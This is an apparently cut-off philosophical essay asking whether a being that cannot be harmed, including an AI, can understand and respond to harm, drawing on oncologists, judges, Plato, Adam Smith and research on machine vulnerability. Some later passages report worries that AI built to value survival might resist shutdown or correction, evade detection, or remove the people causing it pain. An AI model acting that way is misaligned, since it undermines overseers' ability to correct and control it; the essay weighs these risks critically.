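# Can someone who cannot be harmed understand harm well enough to respond to it?

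## What does it mean to know a harm without being able to suffer it?

Most people whose work is to respond to harm have not suffered the harms they respond to. A judge passes sentence for an assault she did not suffer, and most cancer doctors have never had cancer. They rely on second-hand understanding, which comes from other people's reports, behaviour or writing. Some philosophers and psychologists think this understanding is good enough to act on. Others think that only a being that can be hurt can respond well to the hurts of others, and researchers who want machines to care for people have recently adopted that view.

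A doctor can reasonably be said to understand a disease she has never had. A paediatric oncologist who treats teenagers and young adults writes for Elephants and Tea, "I have never had cancer." She learned about it from relatives and patients. As a teenager she watched a distant cousin go through treatment for a sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue, and die. In medical school she read the scans of a close relative with testicular cancer. He did well, but she saw how completely even a good outcome disrupts a life. Her patients taught her more. She now objects to sorting cancers into "good" and "bad" ones, because the label can lead doctors to leave out services a patient needs, and she has trained herself to allow silences so that people can think.

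Some of her colleagues doubt that doctors in her position understand it. In Monash Lens' *When evidence meets empathy*, the oncologist Mahendra Naidoo describes interviewing Dragan Damianovich, a veteran cancer specialist who had developed the disease he had spent decades treating. Damianovich took the full dose of a four-drug chemotherapy that he had long prescribed to others, and one of the drugs damaged his nerves. The damage was grade two, or moderate, on the standard scale, but in practice it crippled him. Naidoo concluded that "until that diagnosis is given to ourselves, we can't really know". Chitra Viswanathan, one of the physicians in MD Anderson's *What our doctors learned from being patients* (2016), says much the same about her own breast cancer.

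Such stories are weaker evidence than they look. In the Bend Bulletin's *No, I am not a better doctor since my cancer diagnosis* (2025), an obstetrician with breast cancer says the illness did not give her more empathy. She adds that an online news outlet had suggested she write about what she learned only as a patient. If editors prefer that kind of story, published accounts will make the experience seem more common than it is. And where a doctor's surprise on falling ill is real, it may come from habit. *Understanding the User's Point of View*, a qualitative study of doctors with cancer, observes that training accustoms doctors to associate illness with patients and not with themselves. A doctor who has stopped imagining herself as a patient has something to learn from becoming one, but perhaps she could have learned it without falling ill. Naidoo, for example, did not have cancer, but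 he changed the way he talks about side-effects because of a conversation with a man who did.

### Harm, vulnerability, precariousness, homeostasis

A being suffers a harm when something makes it worse off. Pain is one way of becoming worse off; injury, loss and death are others, and some of them need not hurt. Philosophers call anything that can become better or worse off a welfare subject, a definition that *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) takes from Long and Sebo. Here, "harmable" describes any such being, including one that has never been harmed.

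Vulnerability means being open to harm and dependent on others, whether or not any harm has come. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) brings together philosophical work on it for a proposal about chatbots that speak to users in a caring voice. On its account, vulnerability is universal because people have bodies, live among others and need care, but circumstances expose some people far more than others. Following the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, the paper distinguishes three sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability, such as the body's capacity to grow a tumour, comes with being human. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty or isolation. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from measures that people take against harm, and the paper gives the example of a system designed to comfort users that deepens their dependence.

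Precariousness is a narrower and more technical idea. It belongs to enactivism, the school that explains minds by the way living bodies keep themselves going. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, start from a network of processes in which each process helps to keep others running and depends on others in turn. A process in the network is precarious if it stops or runs down once the network's support is gone. Their example is a cell. The membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs, and metabolism supplies the parts that repair the membrane. Neither lasts without the other, so the cell has to keep working to "buy time". (Judith Butler uses the same word more loosely, for the exposure of every life to injury, loss and the actions of other people.)

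Homeostasis is the regulation of internal states within the limits that allow survival. According to *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, the body senses how far a variable such as temperature or blood glucose has drifted from its desired value, and uses the error to correct it. In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) propose that hunger, thirst and similar feelings arise when the body departs significantly from balance, so that the organism knows of the trouble and can act on it. If they are right, the most basic bad feelings are how an organism experiences a significant loss of this balance.

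These four ideas are easy to confuse, and an argument can depend heavily on the confusion without anyone noticing. A thermostat corrects errors much as a body does, but a cold room doesn't harm it. A person whose friends have turned against her is worse off even if her temperature and blood sugar don't change.

### The argument and the objection to it

A vulnerability account is any view that makes being harmable a condition of moral skill. Here moral skill means skilled moral response: noticing a harm, weighing it rightly, being moved by it and acting fittingly in the particular case, where no rule settles what to do. In its barest form the argument runs:

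1. Skilled moral response requires a grasp of harm.
2. A grasp of harm requires being harmable.
3. So a being that is not harmable lacks skilled moral response.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not imply that everything that can be harmed has moral skill. Many people can be harmed and are still callous. Published versions of the argument are often more cautious. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes vulnerability and mortality as a path to caring about others and suggests only that robust good conduct "might" depend on it.

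The standard objection is to the second premise. An oncologist can understand cancer without having had it, so a person can understand a harm without suffering it. This refutes the claim that understanding a harm requires having gone through that very harm. But the second premise requires only the capacity to suffer harm, which the oncologist has. If vulnerability is universal among persons, as Xu and colleagues hold, then every other human expert has that capacity too, and none of them can be a counterexample.

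The objector can still argue that if people can understand harms they have not suffered, perhaps the understanding never depended on suffering, and a being that cannot be harmed could acquire it the same way. Whether this argument works depends on how the oncologist came by her understanding. She may have built it from her own fears, illnesses and losses, adapting them to fit what her patients told her, and a being with none of these would have nothing to adapt. Or she may have built it mainly from watching, listening and reading, in which case it is less clear what such a being would lack. Her essay can't be used to tell which is true, because cancer had already hurt her before she treated anyone. Two of her cousins died of it or were dying of it when she visited them, and she writes of experiencing grief as well as witnessing it.

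A second weakness is the word "grasp", because the argument succeeds only if a single sense of it makes both premises true. In a thin sense, grasping a harm means knowing what it does to people, such as which nerves the drug damages, how long the numbness lasts, and that a violinist may have to stop playing. The first premise is then hard to deny, but the second looks weak, since all of this is in books. In a thick sense, grasping a harm requires what-it-is-like knowledge, meaning knowledge of how an experience feels to the one who has it. The second premise is then much more plausible, because it is at least doubtful that a creature without feelings could know how numbness and dread feel. But the first premise now needs its own defence, since it is not clear why a doctor would have to know how the numbness feels in order to lower the dose at the right moment.

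### How far from the harm

"Never having suffered it" covers several situations, and they differ in what a person or being can fall back on.

| Distance from the harm | Example | What there is to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Has never suffered this harm | An oncologist who has never had cancer | Other illnesses, pains, fears and losses |
| Has never felt this kind of harm | A person born unable to feel pain | Grief, fear, illness and injury, but no pain |
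| Has no capacity for harm | A god, perhaps a machine | No hurts of its own; only what it can observe, learn from others or reason out |

The objection takes its examples from people like the oncologist, who can be harmed, so applying its conclusion to beings that cannot be harmed at all is a large extrapolation. People born unable to feel pain are an intermediate case. They can be harmed as much as anyone, since a burn injures them even if they don't feel it, but they have to understand pain, which accounts for a large class of harms, without ever having felt it. If they understand other people's pain well, that would be evidence against the idea that one must have felt a kind of harm to understand it. It would not settle whether one must be capable of being harmed in some way.

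### Noticing, weighing and being moved

Skilled moral response also takes several abilities, and someone may have one without the next. A patient whose chemotherapy has numbed her fingers might come into the clinic with her coat open because she can no longer button it, and not mention the problem.

Her doctor first has to notice the harm, which means seeing the open coat and taking it as a sign of something. Then the doctor has to weigh how bad the harm is for her against the chance that a full dose prolongs her life. Damianovich's neuropathy shows that a harm can be noticed without being weighed well, because the damage was graded correctly but the grade gave a poor idea of how much it mattered. Naidoo objects that a violinist, a builder and a grandfather get the same grade, though each of them loses something different. Last, the doctor has to be moved to act. A doctor could see the numb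 fingers, judge correctly how much they matter to the patient, and still leave the prescription alone because changing it is a nuisance.

Psychologists divide what people loosely call empathy along related lines. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, as when the doctor realizes from the patient's silence that she is embarrassed and frightened. The doctor may remain unmoved. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because she feels it, as when the doctor's own stomach tightens because the patient is frightened. Empathic concern is wanting things to go better for the patient for her own sake, which does not require sharing her fear. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) build the first two into simulated agents that must keep their own internal states in balance. In one design, an agent can observe its partner's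 internal state. In the other, the partner's state directly affects the agent's own, so when the partner's state worsens, the agent's does too.

Cognitive empathy helps people notice harm, and empathic concern is one of the things that moves them to respond. Affective empathy may draw a doctor's attention to a harm or spur her to act, but too much of it can get in the way. The obstetrician in the Bend Bulletin says she could not go on practising without some wall between her patients' tragedies and her own life. Reading feelings accurately does not ensure that someone will respond well. A USC Dornsife article on Damasio's work compares language models that produce sympathetic replies to human sociopaths, who learn in a purely intellectual way how to react to other people's emotions and still hurt them. The comparison assumes that the models feel nothing, but its point about people does not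 depend on that assumption.

There may be no single answer to whether a being that cannot be harmed would understand harm well enough to respond to it. Signs of harm are mostly public, so a patient observer might learn to spot them without ever having been harmed. Judging how bad a harm is seems harder to learn without suffering it, if the badness depends partly on how the harm feels. Even a being that could do both might not be moved to respond, though the argument so far leaves open that it could be moved by something unrelated to having been hurt.

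### Are machines beyond harm?

Machines make the dispute urgent now, but it is not settled that they cannot be harmed. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, count a system as precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued existence or capacity, those conditions can fail, and the changes shape what it does later. By this definition, a chat model that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next is not precarious, but several experimental systems are. In one of these, a simulation by Mohamadi and Yavari, four language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently when it reaches zero. Di Paolo and Thompson would probably disagree, because they hold that a computer model of a self-sustaining system is no more self-sustaining than a model of a river is wet. On that view, the agents' falling power level only represents decay.

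Even if a machine's existence were really precarious, that would not settle whether it can be harmed, because running down might not be bad for it. Many philosophers would say that running down is bad only for something conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) considers whether certain kinds of agency might be enough for a being to matter morally in its own right, even without consciousness. One is the ability to reflect on and endorse one's own beliefs and desires, and a more demanding one is the ability to assess rationally whether they are justified. If such agency is enough, a machine with no body or feelings might still be open to harm, perhaps by having the aims it endorses thwarted.

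The vulnerability argument therefore implies only that machines lack moral skill if they cannot be harmed. It leaves open whether a machine that can be harmed would have that skill. This is awkward for engineers because, if the argument is sound, the only way to build a machine that responds well to harm is to build one that can be harmed. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) discusses a version of this worry, about robots that could truly feel sorry for someone. Making them might amount to inflicting pain on them, and they might try to remove the causes of their pain, which could include the people who had wanted their sympathy.

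## Why might moral skill require being vulnerable oneself?

Philosophers and scientists have offered four reasons for tying moral skill to vulnerability. People may come to know harm only through being harmed themselves. They may learn to respond well only from mistakes that hurt them. A being with nothing to lose may have no motive to care. And some responses, such as consoling the bereaved, may be open only to someone who could be bereaved. The first two reasons support the premise that understanding harm requires being vulnerable to it. The last two would matter even if an invulnerable being understood harm perfectly, because it might still do nothing, or be the wrong one to respond.

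### Knowing harm through one's own

Aristotle gives an early version of this argument in the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on persuasion. In Book II, chapter 8, he defines pity as pain at an undeserved evil that we might expect to befall us or someone close to us. He concludes that people who have lost everything do not feel pity, because they expect nothing worse, and neither do people who think themselves supremely fortunate, because they expect no evil at all. Those who do feel it include people who have come through suffering, the old, the weak and people with families. He also includes the educated, because they reason well.

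In Book IV of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, Rousseau argues that people pity in others only the ills they think they could suffer too. Kings have no pity for their subjects, he says, because they never expect to be ordinary men, and the rich are hard on the poor because they have no fear of becoming poor. He wants a tutor to teach his pupil that the fate of the unfortunate could be his own.

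Aristotle and Rousseau both make pity depend on a person's belief that he could suffer too. A king can lose his throne and starve like anyone else, but he doesn't believe it. Neither writer requires that a person has already suffered. Aristotle's educated man learns that he is vulnerable by reasoning, and Rousseau's pupil learns it by looking at other people's lives. On this view, a doctor who has never had cancer can pity a patient who has it, provided she remembers that she could get it too.

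A king might know exactly what hunger does to a village and still feel no pity, so Aristotle and Rousseau are mainly describing what it takes to feel for others. Their view supports a claim about knowledge only if people who can't imagine a harm happening to them also won't think about it closely enough to understand it. That is plausible for people in general, but it doesn't show that a being whose attention works differently would be unable to understand harm.

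In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines a creature that does everything a moral agent does, such as giving to charity or protecting the weak, but feels nothing. She thinks this "moral zombie" could not really be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie stops. Since the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it does not know how aching arms feel.

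Véliz also argues that people draw on felt pain when they make decisions. When they consider doing something, they imagine how it might affect others, and they react to what they imagine because they remember pain and pleasure. They flinch at the thought of a serious injury, for example. Véliz calls sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, the foundation of an "internal moral lab". Without it, she argues, a machine can only pursue stand-ins for what matters. A machine ordered not to make people cry would wrongly refuse to vaccinate a child. Its designer could add an exception for vaccinations, but eventually the machine would face a case that no exception covers.

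This would explain how people judge new cases without a rule, as skilled moral response requires. The vaccination example is less convincing. A parent who flinches at the needle has to know that the disease is worse than the injection, and she can't learn that from flinching. The example also assumes a machine that follows a list of instructions. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has no such list, so we would need to test whether it fails in unfamiliar cases.

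Véliz anticipates the example of the physician and grants that people don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, she says, can sympathize with a woman in labour and want to help her. The closer the two experiences are, the smaller the gap in empathy is likely to be, but she thinks a general sense of pain and pleasure is enough. This concession protects her view from the example of the oncologist. But if imagination and other people's descriptions can help someone who has only broken a wrist understand childbirth, she needs to explain why they can't give someone who has never felt pain even a partial understanding. Her best answer is probably that a description such as "much worse than a broken wrist" is informative only to someone who has felt some pain to compare it with.

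Her condition also requires more than the capacity to be harmed. Some philosophers think a being that feels nothing could still be harmed when others thwart its aims. If they are right, such a being would be vulnerable but would not meet her condition.

### Learning from mistakes that hurt

Even if people can know about harms they have not felt, they may need to be hurt by their own failures to become good at responding to them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, developed a general account of how people acquire skills and applied it to ethics around 1990. A novice follows rules, like a child who has learned never to lie. With experience she notices features of situations that the rules don't mention, and soon there are too many to weigh one by one, so she has to decide for herself what matters and act on it. From then on she feels successes and failures as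 her own, and is pleased or sorry about them. The Dreyfuses think these feelings help to replace rules with trained perception, until the expert usually just sees what to do. They drew on studies of nurses by Patricia Benner, who found that nurses who held back emotionally tended not to progress.

Suppose a young doctor treating the patient with numb fingers from the earlier example follows the grading scale, does not lower the dose, and later learns that the patient can no longer button her coat. The doctor feels terrible, and with the next patient she looks at the hands. If the Dreyfuses are right, a doctor who could not feel terrible would have learned less from the same information.

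Christov-Moore and colleagues describe something similar for machines in their 2025 paper on embodiment. They say an agent is under stress when it predicts that it is losing the ability to keep itself going and can't immediately fix this. Stress signals that the agent needs to revise its model of the world or its way of acting. They note that in complex animals, severe or accumulated stress often determines how open the animal becomes to change. An agent that its surroundings could never alter would be safe from damage but bad at adapting. They expect an agent that has directly experienced irreversible losses to become cautious about drastic actions.

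One reply is that feedback can come from what happened to someone else. The young doctor's regret is about the patient's hands, and what happened to them gives her the information that should change her practice, whether or not she feels anything. Doctors also learn from case reports and from hospital meetings about deaths and complications, where most of those listening have nothing to regret. Chess programs have learned from the results of games to play better than any human, and few people think losing hurts them. Death is an even clearer case. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state as one in which the agent can no longer act or recover, so an agent can't learn from entering one. Everyone who is careful about death has learned about it from near misses and from the deaths of others.

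A defender of the Dreyfuses could answer that ethics, unlike chess, has no score. A patient may thank her doctor and go home in despair, and the doctor has to recognize this as a failure before she can learn from it. But she can't recognize it through regret, because the doctor who regrets a patient's numb fingers already sees them as a bad result. Regret may help her retain the lesson, and that may be very important for human beings, but no one has shown that every learner needs it.

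A learner has to recognize its failures, and this is a problem for one that cannot be harmed. It would have to rely on people to tell it which results were bad, at least at the start. Whether that is enough depends on how much people can convey in words about the harm they suffer.

### From self-preservation to care

Someone can know about a harm and how to deal with it, and still not bother to act. Véliz follows the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that some feeling must move them. A few scientists now propose making machines vulnerable to give them a source of such feelings.

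In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) write that an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of its own, which is to preserve itself as living things do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how a robot made of soft material with sensors in it could detect a cut in its "skin" that threatened its insides, and start a repair. Man and Damasio also co-wrote *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which warns that machines with only cognitive empathy would resemble sociopaths, and concludes that machines need artificial vulnerability to avoid this.

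Put together, the reasoning has three steps:

1. A machine that must regulate itself to survive will have feelings, or something that does the work of feelings.
2. A machine with such feelings will be averse to harm.
3. A machine that is averse to harm will care about harm to others.

Man and Damasio partly argue for the move from self-regulation to feeling and partly assume it. Like Singer and Damasio, they treat feelings as helping to regulate the body by indicating how it is doing. They suggest that a similar process in a machine might, under certain conditions, give it a source of motivation akin to feeling. This argument concerns what feelings do, and it doesn't show that the machine would feel anything. When they discuss how a robot might become ethical, they begin by assuming one "already capable of genuine feeling". The gap matters by Véliz's standard, because a machine that repaired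 itself and behaved as if a cut hurt, but felt nothing, would be a moral zombie.

The step from feeling to harm aversion is the best supported of the three. Pain and hunger push animals to escape harm, and a state that did not push an agent in this way would hardly function as a bad feeling. But this step makes the machine averse only to harm to itself.

Getting from there to care for others is much harder, and Man and Damasio do it by also requiring an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must likewise act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". That may be a good design, but vulnerability alone does not supply this link, so engineers would have to build it in. Crable also describes a system in which undesired actions upset the machine's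 internal balance and good actions steady it. The designers of such a system have already made the moral judgement about which actions are undesired, and the machine's vulnerability only gives it a reason to comply.

Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) give an argument for this step based on empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions can influence the range of things that happen later. An agent in a terminal state has none, so an agent that wants to last has a reason to keep its options open. Other agents can widen those options or close them off. When agents depend on each other enough, cooperation usually leaves everyone with more options over the long run, so each has a reason to keep the others in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues also propose a less calculating route. An agent is part of the world it acts in, has imperfect control even over its own body, and has no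 fixed boundary between itself and everything else, so a partner that moves predictably with it may come to count as part of itself.

Both routes seem to favour people who are useful or reliable. But a good doctor looks after a dying man who will never do anything for her, and a good nurse looks after a patient with dementia whose behaviour nobody can predict. If another person matters to an agent because he keeps its options open, he stops mattering when he no longer does so, which means the agent isn't showing empathic concern. The idea of an expanding self might avoid this problem if the self did not shrink again when a partner became useless. The paper describes how the boundary of the self could move outward, but doesn't show that it would stay there.

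Being vulnerable may not be enough to make an agent care about others. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) found that simulated self-regulating agents shared food only when the experimenters had made a partner's distress count as the agent's own. People with psychopathy can be injured and killed like anyone else, but they feel little concern for others. Véliz replies that she considers sentience necessary for moral agency, but not sufficient. She also cites research in which the psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that insensitivity to one's own pain may contribute to insensitivity to other people's. That is possible, but something else could cause both.

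Fear for oneself may not be the only motive for responding to harm. *Computer says "No"* (2022), a critique of chatbots that imitate empathy, discusses the psychologist Paul Bloom's idea of rational compassion, a wish to relieve suffering that doesn't involve sharing it. If such a wish can move people by itself, an agent could be moved to respond to harm without fearing for itself, even if Hume is right that beliefs alone are not enough to motivate action.

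One worry about this programme is that a machine that wants to survive might fight the people who try to switch it off. Man and Damasio suggest that a robot with feelings would not be dangerous in this way, provided that it also has empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They accept that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They also think that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities.

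These answers rely on the step from self-concern to care for others, which has the weakest support. If that step fails, engineers will have built a machine with a reason to protect only itself. Crable warns that threatening an AI system with shutdown could lead it to evade detection, and a system that valued its own survival would presumably have a stronger incentive to do so. An indifferent machine may be dangerous too, but that is as much a reason to limit what it can do as to make it afraid.

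### Consoling and being forgiven

A being might know about a harm, know what to do, and want to do it, and still be the wrong one to respond. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do, so he consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well.

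Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, although it would not be foolish to use an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he explains that a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. Anyone could do the mortgage calculation for Adam, but only Adam can make the decision about his father, and he is the one who will feel remorse if it turns out to be wrong.

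Sparrow thinks that moral advice is personal. The same words can be wise from one person and glib from another, partly because of the lives they have led, and the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. He argues that a machine has no such life and so cannot stand behind what it says. He also doubts that machines could feel remorse, since we would have to be able to make sense of guilt blighting a machine's life or forgiveness changing it. People see remorse in one another's faces and bodies, and he thinks no amount of output from a machine could settle whether its remorse was real.

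Sparrow writes about machines, but his point about remorse applies to anything that cannot be harmed. Remorse is painful, and having done something terrible can ruin a person's life. If nothing can make a being worse off, having done wrong can't either. It could apologize and repair the damage, but it would lose nothing by apologizing and have no pain for forgiveness to relieve.

Consolation may work in a similar way. A friend who sits with a dying woman may have nothing useful to say, but the friend will also die one day, and that may be part of why her company helps. Health care raises a further worry about trust. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, who have written on empathy in medicine, think that AI cannot have "experienced empathy". In a passage quoted in *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025), they warn that this creates a risk of manipulation. The risk is real, although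 sharing the human condition doesn't stop people from manipulating one another.

If this argument is sound, it establishes a limit on who may give certain responses, but it doesn't show that those who can't give them fail to understand the harm. A being with no standing to console the dying woman might still respond skillfully by seeing that she needs company more than another scan and telephoning her sister. Most responses to harm, such as lowering a dose or stopping a fight, don't require the person responding to share anything with the victim. A judge's right to pass sentence for assault comes from her office and doesn't depend on whether she has been assaulted herself.

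It is also unclear how much of a life two people must share for one to console the other. Grieving people find comfort in books by writers who died centuries ago and knew nothing about them. Sparrow could reply that the words still came from someone who had lived a human life, and he allows that a machine could offer advice as a book can. Researchers have begun to test whether people accept comfort from something they know is a machine. Even if they do, the machine may not give them what a friend would.

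### Which of these could the physician answer?

If the argument from knowledge requires experience of the same harm, a doctor who understands cancer without having had it is a counterexample. Véliz doesn't require this, so the example counts against her view only if the doctor's understanding doesn't depend on other pains the doctor has felt.

The example alone doesn't answer the other three arguments. To answer the argument from learning, we would need to know that the doctor improved because of what happened to her patients, and that she would have improved even if she hadn't felt bad about it. To answer the argument from motive, we would need to know what motivates her, and whether it would still motivate her if she had nothing to fear for herself. On consolation, she shows that someone can comfort a cancer patient without having had cancer. But she is also going to die, so her example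 doesn't show whether her patients would take the same comfort from someone who would never die.

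## What do the good physician and the good judge show?

Plato compared the physician and the judge in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC, and thought they showed opposite things. In Book III, Glaucon suggests to Socrates that the best physicians are those who have treated the most people, healthy and sick, and that the best judges, likewise, are those who have mixed with all kinds of men. Socrates replies that Glaucon has combined two unlike cases in one question.

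Socrates says physicians would be most skilled if they had learned the principles of medicine, had known a great many sick bodies since childhood, and "themselves had suffered all diseases". Being ill does not spoil their work, because they treat the body with the mind, and a sick man can have a sound mind. Socrates explains why illness helps only when he turns to the judge. A man who has done every kind of wrong, he says, can quickly infer other people's misdeeds from his own soul, as he might infer diseases in the body. So a physician who has been ill recognizes in his patients the diseases he has had himself.

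The judge governs other people's souls with his own, so a life of wrongdoing would damage the soul he judges with. Socrates wants him to have no experience of evil when young, but admits that decent young people are easy to deceive, because they have no "patterns" in themselves that match what bad people are like. The good judge must therefore be old. Over many years he has learned to recognize injustice as "an alien thing in alien souls", by knowledge and "not by experience of his own".

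Only half of Plato's passage therefore supports the modern objection. His physician is better for having been ill, but his judge understands injustice without having been unjust himself.

Even the judge is an imperfect fit, because he understands wrongdoing, not suffering. Socrates keeps him away from injustice because doing wrong corrupts people. Being robbed doesn't make anyone a thief, so this gives no reason to prefer a judge who has never been robbed. An outsider also has less to miss about injustice than about pain, because injustice need not feel like anything in particular to the unjust man, whereas much of what is bad about pain is how it feels. Socrates does say that the judge can discern "how great an evil" injustice is by knowledge alone, which means he can weigh it as well as notice it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates also argues that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering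 it. A reader who accepts that could count injustice as a harm to the wrongdoer that the judge has learned to weigh from outside, but few people who mention judges in this debate today have that kind of harm in mind.

Socrates also describes a cunning man who has done many wrongs and prides himself on seeing through people. He does well among people like himself, because he checks them against the patterns in himself. But he looks stupid among good people, because he is suspicious at the wrong moments and can't recognize an honest character, having nothing like it in himself to compare it with. Socrates is talking about vice, but a physician who has had a mild case of a disease could make the same mistake and think that a patient with a severe case is making a fuss.

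Socrates also does not claim that illness makes a physician kind. Shortly before, he praises Asclepius, the legendary founder of medicine, for declining to treat people whose bodies were diseased throughout, on the grounds that they were no use to themselves or the city. A physician who had suffered every disease might recognize their condition at once and still decline to treat them.

### The modern objection

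People who raise the objection today say about the physician what Plato said about the judge, and they can make a strong case. A paediatric oncologist who has never had cancer may have seen hundreds of children through it, while each of her patients has been through it once. She knows how differently the same drug can affect a four-year-old and a sixteen-year-old, which a survivor may not know. A judge who has never been robbed has heard from victims who lost very little and were terrified, and from others who lost a lot and were hardly bothered. If she had been robbed last month, the defendant might reasonably want a different judge.

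The male obstetrician is a harder case for vulnerability accounts. The oncologist could still get cancer, and someone could still rob the judge, but the male obstetrician will never be in labour. If he is good at his job, responding skilfully to a harm doesn't require even being able to suffer that particular harm.

Suppose he is looking after a woman who has been in labour all night. She has stopped asking questions and says "fine" to everything. He has learned from midwives that a patient who goes quiet may be frightened, so he asks her about it. He notices the harm when she tells him that her last birth ended in an emergency operation, which began before the anaesthetic had fully worked.

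A pregnant woman wants a caesarean straight away, although the baby is well. Her physician has to weigh her dread of another emergency against weeks of recovery from surgery and possible trouble in a later pregnancy. He knows the surgical risks from his training, but he learns how heavily her dread should count partly from her and partly from other women, who have told him how long the memory of such an emergency lasts.

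The physician has been on his feet for fourteen hours, and it would be easiest to tell his patient that everything is going well and leave. But what she has said moves him, so he sits down, goes through the choices with her, and fetches the anaesthetist to explain how they would test the anaesthetic before anyone made a cut. Although he has never given birth, he has done everything that skilled moral response requires.

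### Extending what one already knows

Defenders of vulnerability accounts can reply that the obstetrician guessed "fine" might mean fear because he has hidden fear himself. Perhaps he once lay awake before a knee operation, and thinks of her dread as something like that night but much worse. On this view he, the oncologist and the judge have all been ill, afraid and in pain, and they understand other people's harms by extending what they know of their own.

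Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gives the classic account of how this might work. In the opening section, *Of the Sense of Propriety*, he starts from the fact that nobody directly experiences what another person feels. Even if our brother is on the rack, we cannot perceive his pain through our own senses. We can form an idea of it only by imagining ourselves in his place, and our imagination can copy only "the impressions of our own senses". As evidence, he notes that we pull back our own leg when we see a blow about to land on someone else's, and that a crowd watching a man on a slack rope will twist and balance as he does.

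Smith's observations show that people use their own bodies to understand other people's, but not that this is the only way. He assumes that it is. If he is right, a being with no painful impressions would have nothing to copy.

He also thinks sympathy depends heavily on information. When we come upon someone wailing, we are curious and uneasy, but we don't feel much for them yet. We first ask, "What has befallen you?" We also tend to side against a furious man until we learn what provoked him. So we may draw on our own past feelings to imagine someone else's, but we need to be told what happened to know which feelings to imagine.

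Later in the book, to show that sympathy isn't selfish, Smith says it requires more than putting oneself in another person's situation. When I console you for the death of your only son, he says, I imagine what I would suffer if I were you, rather than what I would suffer if I, with my own character and profession, lost a son. That is how a man can sympathize with a woman in childbirth, although he can't imagine having her pains as himself.

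This allows the male obstetrician to understand his patient, but it gives him more to learn. To imagine being her, he has to know how she differs from him, including what happened the last time she gave birth, and he can't learn that from his own pain. Without that knowledge, he will imagine himself in her situation and be wrong wherever they differ.

Smith gives examples of people who feel, on someone else's behalf, what that person does not feel. We pity a man who has lost his reason, though he may be laughing and singing. A mother listening to her sick baby adds her own terror about the future to what the baby feels, which Smith says is only the discomfort of the moment and "can never be great". His estimate is also a guess, since the baby could not tell him what it felt. The people who pity the man may be right that something terrible has happened to him, even though they are wrong about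 how he feels. Recognizing that someone has been harmed is therefore different from sharing his feeling, and Smith's theory explains how we share feelings better than it explains how we recognize harm.

### How similar must the known harm be?

The obstetrician's knee operation is not much like childbirth. If defenders of the extension view say that he needs experience of a similar harm, they have to say what counts as similar. A kidney stone may be as painful as labour, but labour is often hoped for and ends with a baby. A bad night before surgery is closer than a kidney stone to his patient's dread, but less like her pain. To pick the right comparison, he must already know what is troubling her, which he learned by asking.

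Still, researchers can test the demand for similarity. If it is right, doctors and judges who have suffered something close to a given harm should generally respond to it better than colleagues who haven't.

Defenders can weaken the requirement further, so that any experience of harm satisfies it. Véliz's general sense of pain and pleasure is a condition of this kind. Nearly everyone meets it, which limits what it can explain. A kind obstetrician and one who tells women to stop complaining have both had toothache, so toothache can't be why one of them is better. Some experience of harm might still be necessary, just as every fire needs oxygen even though oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour didn't.

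A doctor may learn from a toothache that pain is bad and that one wants it to stop. He doesn't learn from it that a woman who says "fine" may be terrified, or that the fear left by an operation can outlast the wound by years. He learns those things from patients and colleagues. The less the harm he has suffered has to resemble his patient's, the more of his skill has to come from other people. Defenders who require only "some harm or other" can keep their condition, but they have to grant that much of what a skilled person knows about harm is second-hand.

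### The strip search of Savana Redding

In *Safford Unified School District 1 v. Redding* (2009), the US Supreme Court had to weigh a harm that most of its members had never been in a position to suffer. In October 2003, an assistant principal at a middle school in Arizona suspected a 13-year-old girl, Savana Redding, of giving prescription-strength ibuprofen to other pupils. Another girl he had caught with pills had named her. A search of Redding's backpack found nothing. On his orders, an administrative assistant and the school nurse then told her to undress to her underwear, pull out her bra and shake it, and pull out the elastic of her underpants. They found no pills, and the search partly exposed her breasts and pelvic area.

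Under a 1985 precedent, *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, school officials may not search a pupil in a way that is "excessively intrusive" given her age, sex and the kind of offence they suspect. The nine justices, eight of them men, therefore had to decide how bad such a search is for a girl of 13.

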